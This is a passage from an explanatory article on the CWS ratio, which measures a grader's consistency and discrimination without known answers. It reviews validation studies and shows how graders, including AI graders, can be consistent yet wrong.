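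As a rough guide, if two graders each score 20 items twice, one ratio must be about 3.6 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With 40 items, it must be about 2.4 times the other. This calculation treats the graders as if they had scored separate random samples of items, so it is conservative when they scored the same ones. Resampling makes better use of shared items. It repeatedly draws a set of items, keeps both graders' scores for each one and records the difference between the two reliabilities. If the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero, this is reasonable evidence that one grader is more reliable than the other on items like these.

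Luck matters even more when an organiser picks the best few from a large group. Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, needed experts to judge 43 scenarios of possible financial abuse of an older person. There was no gold standard, so they chose the 33 of 152 health and social care professionals who had the highest CWS ratios. They then used those 33 people's opinions to determine which scenarios counted as abuse when they tested novices.

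Choosing people this way is more defensible than choosing them by job title. The 33 had between 2 and 35 years in their professions, so choosing by seniority alone would have given a different group. But in any large group, some of the people with the highest ratios will have been lucky. If 152 equally skilled graders each scored ten items twice, the 33 highest ratios would still be about two and a half times the group's typical ratio. An organiser can check for this by giving the selected graders a new set of items. If their ratios fall to the level of the whole group, their earlier high ratios were mostly due to luck.

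### When the denominator is zero

A grader who repeats every score exactly has an inconsistency of zero. If the grader gave different items different scores, the ratio is infinite and the intraclass correlation is 1. If the grader gave every item the same score, discrimination is also zero, and both the ratio and the correlation are undefined.

An infinite ratio means that the grader repeated every score exactly, but it may come from very little data. A grader who changes half of all scores on a second look still has a one in 16 chance of repeating four out of four. Even 20 exact repeats are only moderately strong evidence, since a grader who changes one score in seven would manage that about 5% of the time. The organiser should report the number of exact repeats along with the ratio, and collect more repeats if the decision matters. A finer scale may also help, because a grader whose opinion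 moves from 6.1 to 6.4 will give a 6 both times on a scale of whole numbers.

Adding a small constant to the denominator makes the division possible when a grader's inconsistency is zero, but it ranks all such graders by their discrimination alone. Among them, the grader with the most widely spread scores would come first, even if the spread came only from a habit of using the ends of the scale, which is not evidence of skill.

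### Absolute differences instead of squares

Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight. If Grader A's last pair of scores were (8,4) instead of (8,9), A's ratio would fall from 26.7 to 2.7. Weiss and colleagues note that researchers could use absolute differences instead, and they doubt that the consequences of real-life errors are often proportional to the squares of those errors. A ratio of absolute differences is less sensitive to a single slip, but it doesn't follow the F distribution, so the tables no longer apply and the organiser would have to get an interval by resampling. Squares may also suit some jobs better, for instance if one very wrong grade does more damage than several small errors.

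### Labels instead of scores

Graders often assign labels, such as "pass" and "fail" or the type of error in a report, which have no distances to square. The same idea still works with the probability that two labels differ:

ratio for labels = chance that two labels drawn at random differ / chance that two labels for the same item differ

Suppose a grader judges 20 reports twice, passes 9 of them both times, fails 7 both times and changes the verdict on 4. The rate of changed verdicts is 4 / 20, or 0.20. Of all 40 verdicts, 22 (55%) are passes, so two verdicts drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.495. The ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is 0.495 / 0.20, or about 2.5.

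Subtracting the inverse of this ratio from 1 gives 0.60, which is the intraclass kappa, a version of the chance-corrected agreement rate, for one grader's two rounds. Chance agreement is 1 − 0.495 = 0.505, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.60. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) explains that the intraclass kappa is the intraclass correlation from the same kind of analysis of variance that produces the CWS ratio. If the organiser codes a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 and uses the mean squares, the CWS ratio is 4.2 and the intraclass correlation is 0.61. The difference of 0.01 arises because the mean square between items is calculated by dividing by 19 instead of 20.

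The intraclass kappa assumes that the grader has the same underlying pass rate in both rounds. If the grader has become stricter, the analysis treats the change as inconsistency, as it did with Grader A's extra point.

### Comparing pairs instead of repeating scores

Repeated grading takes time, and graders may remember their earlier grades. Herowati and colleagues avoid it by asking experts to compare items in pairs. For each pair, the expert gives a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that the first item is completely preferable. The value for the reverse comparison is 1 minus this number.

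The method then relies on a property called additive consistency:

preference for 1 over 3 = preference for 1 over 2 + preference for 2 over 3 − 0.5

An expert who prefers report 1 to report 2 at 0.7, and report 2 to report 3 at 0.6, should prefer report 1 to report 3 at 0.8. If the expert answers 0.5 instead, that is 0.3 away from what the other two answers imply. With n items, there are n − 2 ways to predict each comparison, one through each remaining item. Herowati and colleagues use these predictions in place of repeated judgments when they calculate the ratio. They keep discrimination in the ratio because an expert who answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent by this measure.

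The predictions can fall outside the scale, which runs from 0 to 1. If the first two preferences are both 0.9, the third should be 1.3. Herowati and colleagues considered cutting such values off at 1 but objected that this would treat different cases as equal, so they compress the whole range to fit between 0 and 1. Even with compression, an expert who sensibly answers 1 to the third question, the highest number available, still breaks the rule.

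Additive consistency also differs from giving the same judgment when an item is repeated. An expert whose preferences change from week to week can still give coherent answers on any one day, particularly if they can see their earlier answers and make the new ones fit. Forecasting studies by Wright and his collaborators found no relationship between coherence and calibration, which is another reason not to assume that the two kinds of consistency can replace each other. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs, whereas scoring each item twice takes 20 judgments.

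### Separate numbers for bias, discrimination and variation

A single ratio doesn't show why a grader did badly. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, separate bias, discrimination and variation for each judge at a wine competition. Their aim was to identify judges with unusual scoring patterns and find out which characteristic was responsible, so that organisers could train or select judges better. A simple model with these three parameters is

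score = bias + discrimination × item's quality + noise

where each grader has their own bias, their own discrimination and their own amount of noise, which is the variation. The model needs a fixed scale for quality, for example an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise doubling every item's quality and halving every grader's discrimination would give the same scores.

Suppose one grader has a discrimination of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a discrimination of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With two repetitions, both should have a CWS ratio of about 9. With the model, an organiser can see that the second grader's scores cover half the range of the first's, and can stretch them to correct this. The model also estimates how strict each grader is, whereas taking two points off every score doesn't change a grader's CWS ratio.

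Nobody observes an item's quality directly, so the model infers it from the whole panel's scores. "Discrimination" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the CWS ratio: how closely a grader's scores follow the differences that the panel as a whole sees. A pig breeding judge with firm but unusual views could have a very high CWS ratio, but this model would assign the judge low discrimination and treat much of their disagreement with the panel as noise. With repeated scores, a fuller model could separate the judge's lasting opinions from real noise.

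### Setting up the repeats

Every grader must score the same items under essentially the same conditions, because a more varied set of items raises the ratio even if the grader's skill is unchanged. They should also use the same scale. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the ratio, but a scale with only three points may hide small differences between items and small changes in a grader's judgment.

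Graders should not know which items will be repeated. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* models a decision as sampling several cues from the case or from memory. A second decision is a new sample only if the expert doesn't recognise the case or has forgotten the first answer. The pilots whom Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins tested in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* may have recognised repeated cases and remembered their first answers, in which case their second answers were not new samples.

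The heart failure study hid its repeats among other cases. The physicians rated 45 patients, and five of those patients appeared twice without the physicians' knowledge. Herowati and colleagues object that this is a lot of work for ten useful judgments. But the other 40 patients need not go to waste. An organiser can estimate the noise from the repeated cases and the total variation from one score for each of the 45 patients:

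reliability = 1 − V(noise) / V(single scores)

This gives a much better estimate of how much the physician's judgments vary between patients, if the repeated patients are chosen at random. The noise estimate still depends on only five pairs, so repeating 20 cases would be safer.

Putting the items in a new random order makes it harder for graders to remember a score from an item's position. Organisers can also change names, dates and formatting if this doesn't affect the quality being judged. After the last item, organisers can ask graders which items they recognised and check whether the scores for those items changed less than the others.

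No single waiting time between repeated judgments suits every task. A grader may forget one of 200 short answers within a day but remember a striking 30-page report for months. Waiting longer reduces the effect of memory, but it also gives the grader time to learn or adopt a new standard, and either change increases the measured inconsistency. Weiss and colleagues note that some tasks can be done meaningfully only once, and that an analyst must be willing to assume that judgments made at different times are comparable.

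## Does the ratio find the people who perform better?

The most direct way to test the CWS ratio is to give people a task with known correct answers, calculate their ratios without using those answers, and check whether people with higher ratios were more accurate. Weiss and colleagues did this in 2009 with mental arithmetic and golf putting. Most other researchers have compared groups they already believed differed in skill, or have checked whether ratios rise with training.

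### Mental arithmetic

Twenty students in Los Angeles added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Weiss and colleagues encouraged people who thought they were bad at maths to take part, since no measure can rank people who are all equally good. Each addition stayed on the screen for three seconds and each multiplication for five, which left little time for step-by-step calculation. The students had to answer within 30 seconds of seeing the problem, and earned a small bonus if they came within 5% of the correct answer.

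Students added or multiplied two two-digit numbers, a two-digit and a three-digit number, or two three-digit numbers, which made six types of problem. Each type had 64 problems, and the students did every problem twice, for a total of 768 questions each. The researchers calculated each student's ratio for each type and averaged the six.

They also ranked the students by how far their answers were, on average, from the correct ones. The rank correlation between high ratios and small errors was 0.46, or 0.50 without one student whose average ratio was far above everyone else's. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.) If the two measures follow the usual bell-curve pattern, 0.46 means that in a random pair of students, the one with the higher ratio is also the more accurate about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only 20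 students, the correlation is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from just above 0 to about 0.75.

The ratio agreed much better with another measure of accuracy, the correlation between a student's answers and the correct ones. Students' rankings on the two measures agreed at 0.86. Neither measure penalises a steady bias, such as answers that are always 10% too high, but the average error does.

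The average error also depended mostly on the hardest problems. Weiss and colleagues averaged the errors for the six types of problem without rescaling them, and the product of two three-digit numbers can be close to a million. They published detailed results for two students, one of the best and one of the worst, and these multiplications accounted for 90% and 78% of their total error. The average ratio gave the easier problems more influence, so part of the gap between the two rankings may come from the averaging rather than a failure to detect skill.

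The ratio did not reliably show which problems were harder. The strong student's ratio was 17 for the easiest type, adding two two-digit numbers, but 41 for adding a two-digit number to a three-digit one. This is probably because the correct answers were more spread out in the second set, ranging from 221 to 1,075 rather than from 33 to 194.

The researchers also tested whether students used the right kind of rule to combine the numbers. When two numbers are added, for example, raising the first by ten should raise the answer by ten whatever the second number is. Most students followed the right rule, whether or not they were accurate, so this measure had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05).

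### Golf putting

In the second experiment, 12 experienced golfers aged 18 to 22 each made 42 putts towards a cross taped on flat artificial turf. They putted from nine starting points, which were 1.2, 1.4 or 1.5 metres from the cross. Weiss and colleagues measured accuracy by how far from the cross each ball stopped. They calculated the ratio only from how far each ball travelled, without using its direction or its distance from the cross. A golfer could therefore get a high ratio by hitting the ball different distances from different starting points, and the same distance each time from the same point.

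The rank correlation between the ratio and accuracy was 0.68, with a rough 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.90. This is impressive for a measure that leaves out so much, particularly since the starting points differed by at most 30 centimetres and the golfers' average errors were roughly 12 to 22 centimetres. Counting successful putts would hardly have separated the golfers, because only 4 of the 504 balls stopped on the cross.

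### Why closeness to the group's average did better

Weiss and colleagues also measured how close each person's answers or putts were to the group's average for the same item. In both experiments, this consensus measure correlated more strongly with average error than the ratio did. The last column of the table converts each correlation to a percentage of pairs, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

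| Task | Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | Pairs in which the person who does better on the measure is also more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | CWS ratio | 0.46 | 66% |
| Arithmetic | Closeness to the group's average | 0.70 | 75% |
| Putting | CWS ratio | 0.68 | 74% |
| Putting | Closeness to the group's average | 0.89 | 85% |

To see why, split each response into four parts:

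response = truth + shared error + own error + noise

The shared error is the mistake that the group makes on average about an item, and the own error is one person's lasting departure from the group. In a large group, own errors and noise cancel out in the average, which leaves the truth plus the shared error. Therefore:

expected squared distance from the group's average = (own error)² + V(noise)

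expected squared distance from the truth = (shared error + own error)² + V(noise)

If the shared error is zero, the two distances are the same, and the group's average works as well as an answer key. The ratio's denominator contains only the noise, so a golfer who hits every ball 20 centimetres too far can have an excellent ratio but will be far from both the cross and the group's average.

The advantage disappears if the group shares a large error. Suppose 11 golfers leave every ball 20 centimetres short because the turf is slower than they expect, while the twelfth adjusts and hits the cross. The twelfth is the most accurate and also the furthest from the average. The real golfers were experienced and the task was familiar, so their shared error was probably small. An organiser without a gold standard can't measure the graders' shared error and has to assume it is small.

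Consensus also did not do better than the ratio on every measure of accuracy. When Weiss and colleagues ranked the students by how strongly their answers correlated with the correct ones, agreement with that ranking was only 0.50 for consensus, compared with 0.86 for the ratio. This suggests that consensus may be more useful when graders' scores must be at the right level, and the ratio when the scores only have to put the items in the right order. But this is one result from 20 people and may not hold for other tasks.

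### Comparing experts with novices

Outside the laboratory, researchers have usually tested the ratio by asking whether it is higher for experts than for other people. In *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002), Shanteau, Weiss and two co-authors reanalysed earlier studies of auditors, agricultural judges and personnel selection. The ratio separated groups of auditors by level of expertise and revealed differences between subspecialties of agricultural judges. Weiss and Shanteau's original 2003 paper on the ratio added the example of physicians estimating the probability of heart failure.

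In a later comparison, professional ergonomists, who study how work affects the body, judged the risk of upper limb disorders. Their ratios were higher than those of ergonomics students and of other professionals who regularly make such judgments. Weiss and colleagues report similar results from a study of occupational therapists.

All these comparisons require the researchers to decide who the experts are before testing the ratio. Weiss and colleagues accept that this is circular, but think it is unavoidable in the early stages of research. If people with better job titles have higher ratios, both measures may reflect skill, or both may reflect something else, such as familiarity with the terms in the case descriptions. If the ratios don't differ, either the ratio or the titles could be a poor measure of skill.

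This circularity is a problem because people use the ratio when they distrust job titles. Harries and colleagues, who used it to choose judges of elder abuse scenarios, wrote that neither experience, education nor position guarantees expert ability. If they are right, the ratio can match experience closely without being a good measure of expertise. Replacing the ratio with another statistic does not solve the problem. In *Determining air traffic controller proficiency*, researchers used a computer to cluster trainees and professional controllers by their performance in a simulation, then measured how far each trainee was from the expert cluster. But they also had to start by presuming that professionals are experts.

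Even a real difference between groups doesn't show that the ratio can identify the best person within a group. If one profession's ratios averaged half a standard deviation higher than another's, a random member of the first profession would have a higher ratio than a random member of the second only about 64% of the time.

In *People who judge people*, Weiss, Shanteau and Harries (2006) used a better test for individuals. They asked occupational therapy students to prioritise clients before and after specific training. The students' ratios rose considerably, although getting used to the task could explain some of the rise. More usefully, students with higher ratios before training tended to have higher ratios afterwards and better course grades. Grades are an imperfect measure of skill, and general ability or diligence could raise both grades and ratios, but the researchers did not have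 to decide in advance which students were experts.

### Air traffic control

Researchers can count some outcomes of an air traffic controller's work, such as separation errors, which occur when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. But good controllers make too few errors for the counts to distinguish between them. Shanteau and his colleagues therefore applied the ratio to a simplified computer simulation of the job. Participants handled the same traffic scenarios repeatedly, and the researchers calculated the ratio from how long the aircraft took to cross the sector.

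The ratio fell when the researchers added more aircraft and rose as participants practised. It kept rising long after the number of errors had levelled off. Weiss (2007), in *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members*, a report to the US Air Force, adds that the people who were best at the start were generally still best at the end. Among teams, too, the weaker ones improved with practice but didn't catch up. If early rankings last, an organiser might be able to choose people after a short trial.

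It is harder to tell whether the late improvement reflected greater skill, because errors had levelled off and could no longer be used to confirm it. A participant who had settled into a routine would also repeat their crossing times more closely, whether or not the routine was good. Discrimination is also an odd measure of skill here, because an excellent controller might get aircraft through a busy sector almost as quickly as through a quiet one, and would then show little discrimination between scenarios.

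The researchers also had to find the right behaviour to measure. Weiss and colleagues write that crossing time "eventually came to be recognized" as the best choice. If researchers try several measures and keep the one whose ratio behaves as they expected, its success is weaker evidence than it looks. Testing a new group of participants, with crossing time chosen in advance, would be fairer.

Researchers later applied the ratio to working controllers in realistic simulations, where higher ratios went with fewer separation errors. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of job titles because the errors matter in themselves. But the ratio helps in choosing people only if the association holds among controllers who face the same traffic. Heavier traffic can both lower the ratio and cause more errors, which would link the two even if all controllers were equally skilled.

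Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) show how much the choice of behaviour matters in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*. They did not calculate the ratio, but they gave five experienced controllers and nine trainees the same conflict between two aircraft four times. They used mirror images and hid the repeats among other scenarios so that participants would not recognise the conflict. It was symmetrical, so redirecting either aircraft worked equally well.

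Only three of the 14 participants, all trainees, redirected the same aircraft every time. If everyone had tossed a coin, about two would have done so. But eight participants always had the same aircraft pass behind the other, far more than chance would explain. One of the eight redirected each aircraft twice, so a measure based only on which aircraft was redirected would class this person as inconsistent. Westin and colleagues could classify every participant as consistent in at least one of four ways, so a researcher who chooses the definition after seeing the data can make almost anyone look consistent.

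In an earlier project, a decision aid recommended solutions to controllers. The controllers weren't told that half of the recommendations were their own past solutions. They accepted these more often than other people's solutions, but still rejected almost a quarter of them. Some of these rejections may reflect inconsistency, though people may also react differently to a solution when a machine suggests it.

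### Pilots who may have remembered their answers

Pauley and colleagues asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. Flight experience was unrelated to the ratio, and the three groups' ratios did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

The geography students may have remembered their first ratings or given similar ratings to everything. Memory can badly distort the comparison. Suppose an expert's and a novice's stable opinions both have a variance of 4 across scenarios, but the expert's noise has a variance of 1 and the novice's has a variance of 4. If both rate every scenario afresh twice, their expected ratios are about 9 and 3. If the novice instead remembers and repeats 80% of the first ratings while the expert still judges every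 scenario afresh, the novice's ratio rises to about 19, although the novice's judgment is no better.

Pauley and colleagues then ran a second study with qualified pilots and added a blocking task to reduce their reliance on memory. This time, pilots with more flight experience had higher ratios. The researchers concluded that the new procedure was a more valid measure of expertise.

Their explanation is plausible, but the second study had different participants and no novices. The researchers also changed the procedure after the first version failed to show the expected result. They could have isolated the effect of memory by randomly assigning pilots to the two procedures. Flight experience is also an uncertain measure of skill, so the two studies are only weak evidence that the ratio finds the pilots with the best judgment.

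### Small samples and few independent tests

The two experiments with hidden answers had 32 participants in total, but estimating a correlation of about 0.5 to within 0.1 either way would take more than 200. Weiss and colleagues also sought out students with a wide range of ability, which makes a high correlation more likely. The ratio may be less informative for an organiser choosing among similarly qualified specialists.

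Weiss, Shanteau or both worked on most of the studies with favourable results, including those of auditors, ergonomists, occupational therapy students and participants in the simplified air traffic simulation. Pauley and colleagues ran the main outside test, and its result depended on the procedure. Other researchers have used the idea without testing it in the same way. One of the four tasks in EXPERTise, a set of computer tests described in *Identifying Diagnostic Experts*, draws on Weiss and Shanteau to measure whether people can tell useful cues from irrelevant ones. As of 2026, no large independent study seems to have compared people's ratios with correct answers that weren't used to calculate them.

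A moderate correlation can still be useful. If the true correlation is 0.46 and an organiser picks the quarter of candidates with the highest ratios, those chosen will be, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than the whole pool. Picking the most accurate quarter would raise this to about 1.3, but that requires knowing the answers. The ratio is a reasonable way to improve a panel, but a small difference in ratio is a poor reason to trust one person over another.

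Researchers disagree about whether results from arithmetic and putting apply to fields without correct answers. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued that performance can be measured meaningfully only against an agreed gold standard. Weiss and colleagues reply that if the ratio detects skill where the answers are known, people can have more confidence in it where they are not. Their argument is reasonable for noise but weaker for lasting errors. Golfers see where every ball stops, and students have had years of marked arithmetic, so both have had many chances to correct mistakes, but a grader who never learns the right answers could keep the same mistaken standard for a whole career.

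A better test would use fields where the correct answer becomes known only later. For example, researchers could calculate doctors' ratios from their initial diagnoses, then compare the ratios with the doctors' accuracy once biopsies had shown the correct diagnoses.

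## How can a consistent, discriminating grader still be wrong?

A grader can apply a mistaken standard consistently. Suppose a fourth grader, D, scores the same four reports as Graders A, B and C, but doesn't read them and rewards length alone. D's scores are (9,9), (3,3), (7,8) and (1,1), which average 9, 3, 7.5 and 1, with an overall average of 5.125. The squared distances of the four averages from 5.125 add up to 42.19, so discrimination is 2 × 42.19 / 3, or 28.13. D changed only one score, by one point, so inconsistency is (0.25 + 0.25) / 4, or 0.125. The CWS ratio is 28.13 / 0.125 = 225, compared with 26.7 for Grader A.

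Now suppose A's averages reflect the reports' true quality. The table compares how far each report is from the average according to A and according to D.

| Report | A's average | Distance from 5.5 | D's average | Distance from 5.125 | Product of the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −3 | 9 | 3.875 | −11.625 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −1 | 3 | −2.125 | 2.125 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.375 | 2.375 |
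| 4 | 8.5 | 3 | 1 | −4.125 | −12.375 |

The products add up to −19.5. Dividing that sum by the square root of 20 × 42.19, the two graders' sums of squared distances, gives a correlation of −0.67 between D's scores and quality. An organiser would do better to reverse D's scores than to use them as they are.

D's high ratio isn't luck either. The lower limit of its 95% interval is 225 / 9.98, or 22.5, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.91. More repetitions would only confirm that D is very reliable. If the organiser combined A's and D's scores and weighted each grader by the inverse of their noise variance, D would count four times as much as A, and the combined scores would rank the best report last and the worst first.

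### Why irrelevant features raise the ratio

The ratio depends on how strongly a grader responds to the items, whatever the grader is responding to. Suppose a grader's stable opinion has two ingredients:

stable opinion = b × quality + c × length

If quality and length are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the ratio estimates

1 + k × (b² + c²) / V(noise)

where k is the number of repetitions. Attention to length raises the ratio exactly as much as attention to quality. With two repetitions and a noise variance of 0.5, a grader who responds only to quality (b = 1, c = 0) has a ratio of about 5, and their scores have a correlation of 0.82 with quality. If the grader also starts to reward length, twice as strongly (c = 2), the ratio rises to about 21 and the correlation falls to 0.43.

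In some sets of reports, longer reports tend to be better because careful writers have more to say. A grader who rewards length may then be fairly accurate, at least until writers notice and start padding their reports.

People making hiring decisions often see irrelevant information about candidates. The reanalysis of personnel selection in *Performance-based assessment of expertise* found that irrelevant attributes were "more informative than relevant attributes". This probably means that people's reactions to irrelevant attributes revealed more about their expertise. Almost everyone knows that a candidate's experience should count, so novices may discriminate on it as well as professionals do, but it may take training to disregard a candidate's looks. Discriminating on an irrelevant attribute would then show poor judgment, even though it raises the overall ratio. If "informative" instead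 means that people's decisions depended more on the irrelevant attributes, they made the same mistake as Grader D.

Professionals seem to handle irrelevant information differently from students. Lebsack (2001), in *The effects of expertise and information relevance on information search strategy*, asked 40 human resource professionals and 40 students to choose a museum curator from six candidates. Participants could look up eight attributes of each candidate. When some attributes were irrelevant, the professionals looked up less information than the students, who looked up about the same amount either way. But the experiment did not measure whether the professionals picked the better curator.

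Sometimes a grader relies only on irrelevant features. An astrologer who follows a rulebook can give different forecasts for different birth charts, and the same forecast whenever a chart is repeated. Larrick and Feiler, who gave this example, require an expert's performance to be both superior and reproducible, but repeated judgments test only whether it is reproducible.

### Easy items and coarse scales

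An organiser can raise every grader's ratio by adding a few terrible items. Suppose 18 ordinary reports have stable scores with a mean of 6 and a variance of 0.5, and the grader's noise has a variance of 1. With two repetitions, the ratio should be about 2. If the organiser adds two reports that the grader scores at about 1, the variance of the stable scores rises to 2.8 and the ratio to about 6.6. The grader is no better at telling the ordinary reports apart, though that is probably the skill the organiser needs.

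Easy items can also make graders look more consistent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), an AI grader judged three times whether answers to medical and science questions met particular criteria. Pairs of verdicts disagreed 5.1% of the time on average, but 11.1% of the time on uncertain criteria, which between 10% and 90% of sampled answers met. The remedy is to test graders on the mix of items they will grade in practice and to calculate a separate ratio for the close cases.

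A coarse scale can hide noise. Suppose a grader's stable opinion is that five of ten reports deserve a 2 and the other five an 8, and the noise in each grade has a standard deviation of 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ratio should be about 21. If the grader can only pass or fail reports, with the pass mark at 5, the noise has to reach three standard deviations to change a verdict. There is then a 97% chance that the grader will repeat every verdict, in which case the ratio is infinite. But if all the reports were close to the pass mark, small changes of opinion would change many verdicts.

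A grader can also lose information by using only a few of the scores on a scale. One who twice gives the same nine reports a 7 and an obviously broken one a 2 has an infinite ratio, but the scores don't show which of the nine is best. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes an AI grader for the psychological safety of chatbots, warns that high agreement "can be an artifact of everyone bunching at the ceiling". Organisers can check for this by counting how often each grader uses each score.

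Researchers can also compare graders with one that always gives the same answer. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much AI graders' verdicts change with the wording of their instructions, makes this comparison for coherence scores on a five-point scale. Always answering 4 would match the official label 34.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The best of 25 AI graders matched it 45.2% of the time, only 10.4 percentage points more often than the constant answer.

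### Disguised repeats

Graders who remember their first answers can repeat the random errors in them, as the pilots and geography students in the risk study may have done. Wine competitions can easily prevent this because glasses of the same wine look alike. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed four years of tests in which each panel received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Each year, 65 to 70 judges took part. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold.

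Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Adding bad wines to a test would therefore probably raise a judge's ratio, both by spreading out the scores and by reducing the noise.

Disguised repeats don't expose a grader with a mistaken standard. *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009) proposes a threshold for experts: a weighted kappa of 0.7 between a judge's repeated scores. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies would qualify. Grader D would qualify, with a weighted kappa of 0.99 if the penalty for a miss grows with the square of its size.

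### Why simple rules get high ratios

Even a grader who uses only relevant features can get a misleadingly high ratio by ignoring most of them. Suppose a report's quality is the sum of four independent features, each with a variance of 1. A careful grader assesses all four, but each assessment has a noise variance of 0.5. A second grader only counts references, which stand for one of the four features, and makes very few mistakes.

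| | Careful grader | Reference counter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of stable opinions | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of noise | 2 | 0.02 |
| Expected CWS ratio, two repetitions | 5 | 101 |
| Correlation between scores and quality | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The careful grader is much more accurate but has a far lower ratio, because each extra feature that takes judgment adds noise. A computer program that counted the references would never miscount, so its ratio would be infinite.

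The students in the curator experiment tended to use simple rules in which a candidate's strength in one area can't make up for a weakness in another, such as rejecting everyone without a particular degree. The professionals changed their strategy depending on how much of the information was relevant. If both groups had judged the candidates twice, this difference alone might have made the students more consistent.

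One safeguard is to choose items on which simple rules fail. *JudgeSense* tested some simple rules on its items and found that none did better than chance. An organiser who suspects that graders are counting references could include good reports with few references and bad ones with many.

Another check is to ask for a score on each criterion and calculate a ratio for each. The reference counter would then have a ratio near 1 for the quality of the reasoning, unless they gave the same score for everything. The organiser can also use a regression to check how much of a grader's overall verdict the separate scores explain. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues call this "schematic adherence" in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) and use it to detect AI graders that depart from their own rubric. A low figure means that something other than a weighted sum of the criteria affects the verdict. A high figure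 is harder to interpret, because a halo effect can pull all the separate scores towards an overall impression based on the report's length.

Splitting a judgment into separate scores may also make the best graders less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from lists of the visible features, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees were more accurate when they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate when they used the list. Organisers could therefore ask for the overall verdict before the separate scores, so that the scores can't influence the verdict.

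### Severity and gaming

Taking two points off every score leaves the ratio unchanged but can change decisions. If a report needed an average of 5 to pass, Grader A would then pass one of the four reports instead of two.

Cao and Stokes can measure a judge's bias only relative to the rest of the panel. If every judge is two points too harsh, none of them will look biased. The organiser needs some items with known scores to detect the shared bias.

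A grader who knows how the ratio works can also raise it deliberately. The easiest way is to score by a rule unrelated to quality, such as giving a 9 to reports with an even number of pages and a 2 to the others. This takes seconds per report and produces an infinite ratio. Keeping notes of earlier scores would also work if the grader can recognise the repeats. The students and golfers in the experiments with hidden answers knew nothing about the ratio and were trying to be accurate, so those experiments don't show how well the ratio works when people have a reason to game it.

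The same problem can develop without any cheating. If an organiser keeps the graders with the highest ratios every year and replaces the rest, the panel may gradually fill with people who use simple rules, because they tend to have higher ratios than careful graders. To prevent this, the organiser also has to select on something that a simple rule can't satisfy, since hiding the formula won't help.

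### Items that differ in only one respect

Pairs of nearly identical items can show what a grader is responding to. The organiser makes some pairs that differ only in quality and others that differ only in something irrelevant. A good grader gives the two items different scores in the first kind of pair and the same score, apart from noise, in the second.

Researchers have long used the second kind to study bias in hiring. In *Gender and Attractiveness Biases in Hiring Decisions* (1996), 112 managers each evaluated four equivalent résumés with photographs of an attractive or less attractive man or woman. Since the résumés were equivalent, a manager who systematically preferred one type of photograph was both distinguishing between candidates and treating them unfairly. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025), Ye, Wang and colleagues set out to quantify biases in AI graders. These biases can be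 as stable as Grader D's.

An organiser can compare the effects of relevant and irrelevant features by varying both in the same test. For example, the organiser could take a good report and a weak one, make a long and a short version of each, and ask a grader to score all four versions twice.

| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Good report | 9, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Weak report | 8, 8 | 3, 3 |

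The ordinary ratio for these scores is 129. The analysis of variance splits its numerator into three parts, each of which can be divided by the same inconsistency, 0.125:

- Quality: the good report averages 1.25 points more than the weak one, which gives a ratio of 25.
- Length: the long versions average 4.75 points more than the short ones, which gives a ratio of 361.
- Combination: length matters slightly more for the weak report than for the good one, which gives a ratio of 1.

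The average of 25, 361 and 1 is 129. This grader notices quality, but most of the high overall ratio comes from length. In practice, the organiser would need several different reports, because a grader's reaction to one good and one weak report may not be typical.

*Attractiveness, gender, aptitude* reports an experiment in which 58 professional recruiters rated eight applicants who differed in gender, attractiveness and aptitude. Both attractiveness and aptitude affected the ratings. Recruiters rated men higher for a managerial job usually associated with men, and women higher for one usually associated with women. Averaging over the two jobs could have hidden this bias, so organisers should check whether an irrelevant feature matters more in some situations than in others.

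Pairs of reports are harder to make than pairs of photographs. Cutting a report from 30 pages to 10 may also remove evidence, and a grader would then be right to give the short version a lower score. Changing the font or the author's name is less likely to affect the report's quality. To create a difference in quality, the organiser can add a false calculation or an invented citation to a copy of a sound report.

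### A few known answers

These damaged copies have partly known answers, because the organiser knows which report in each pair is better without needing to know what score either deserves. Even a few pairs can be useful. Suppose a good grader prefers the better report in 90% of pairs, while a grader who looks only at length is right half the time because the organiser has balanced the lengths. If passing requires getting at least eight of ten pairs right, the good grader will pass 93% of the time and the other about 5% of the time. Mixing these pairs with ordinary work also makes the test harder to game, because a rule based on page numbers would fail.

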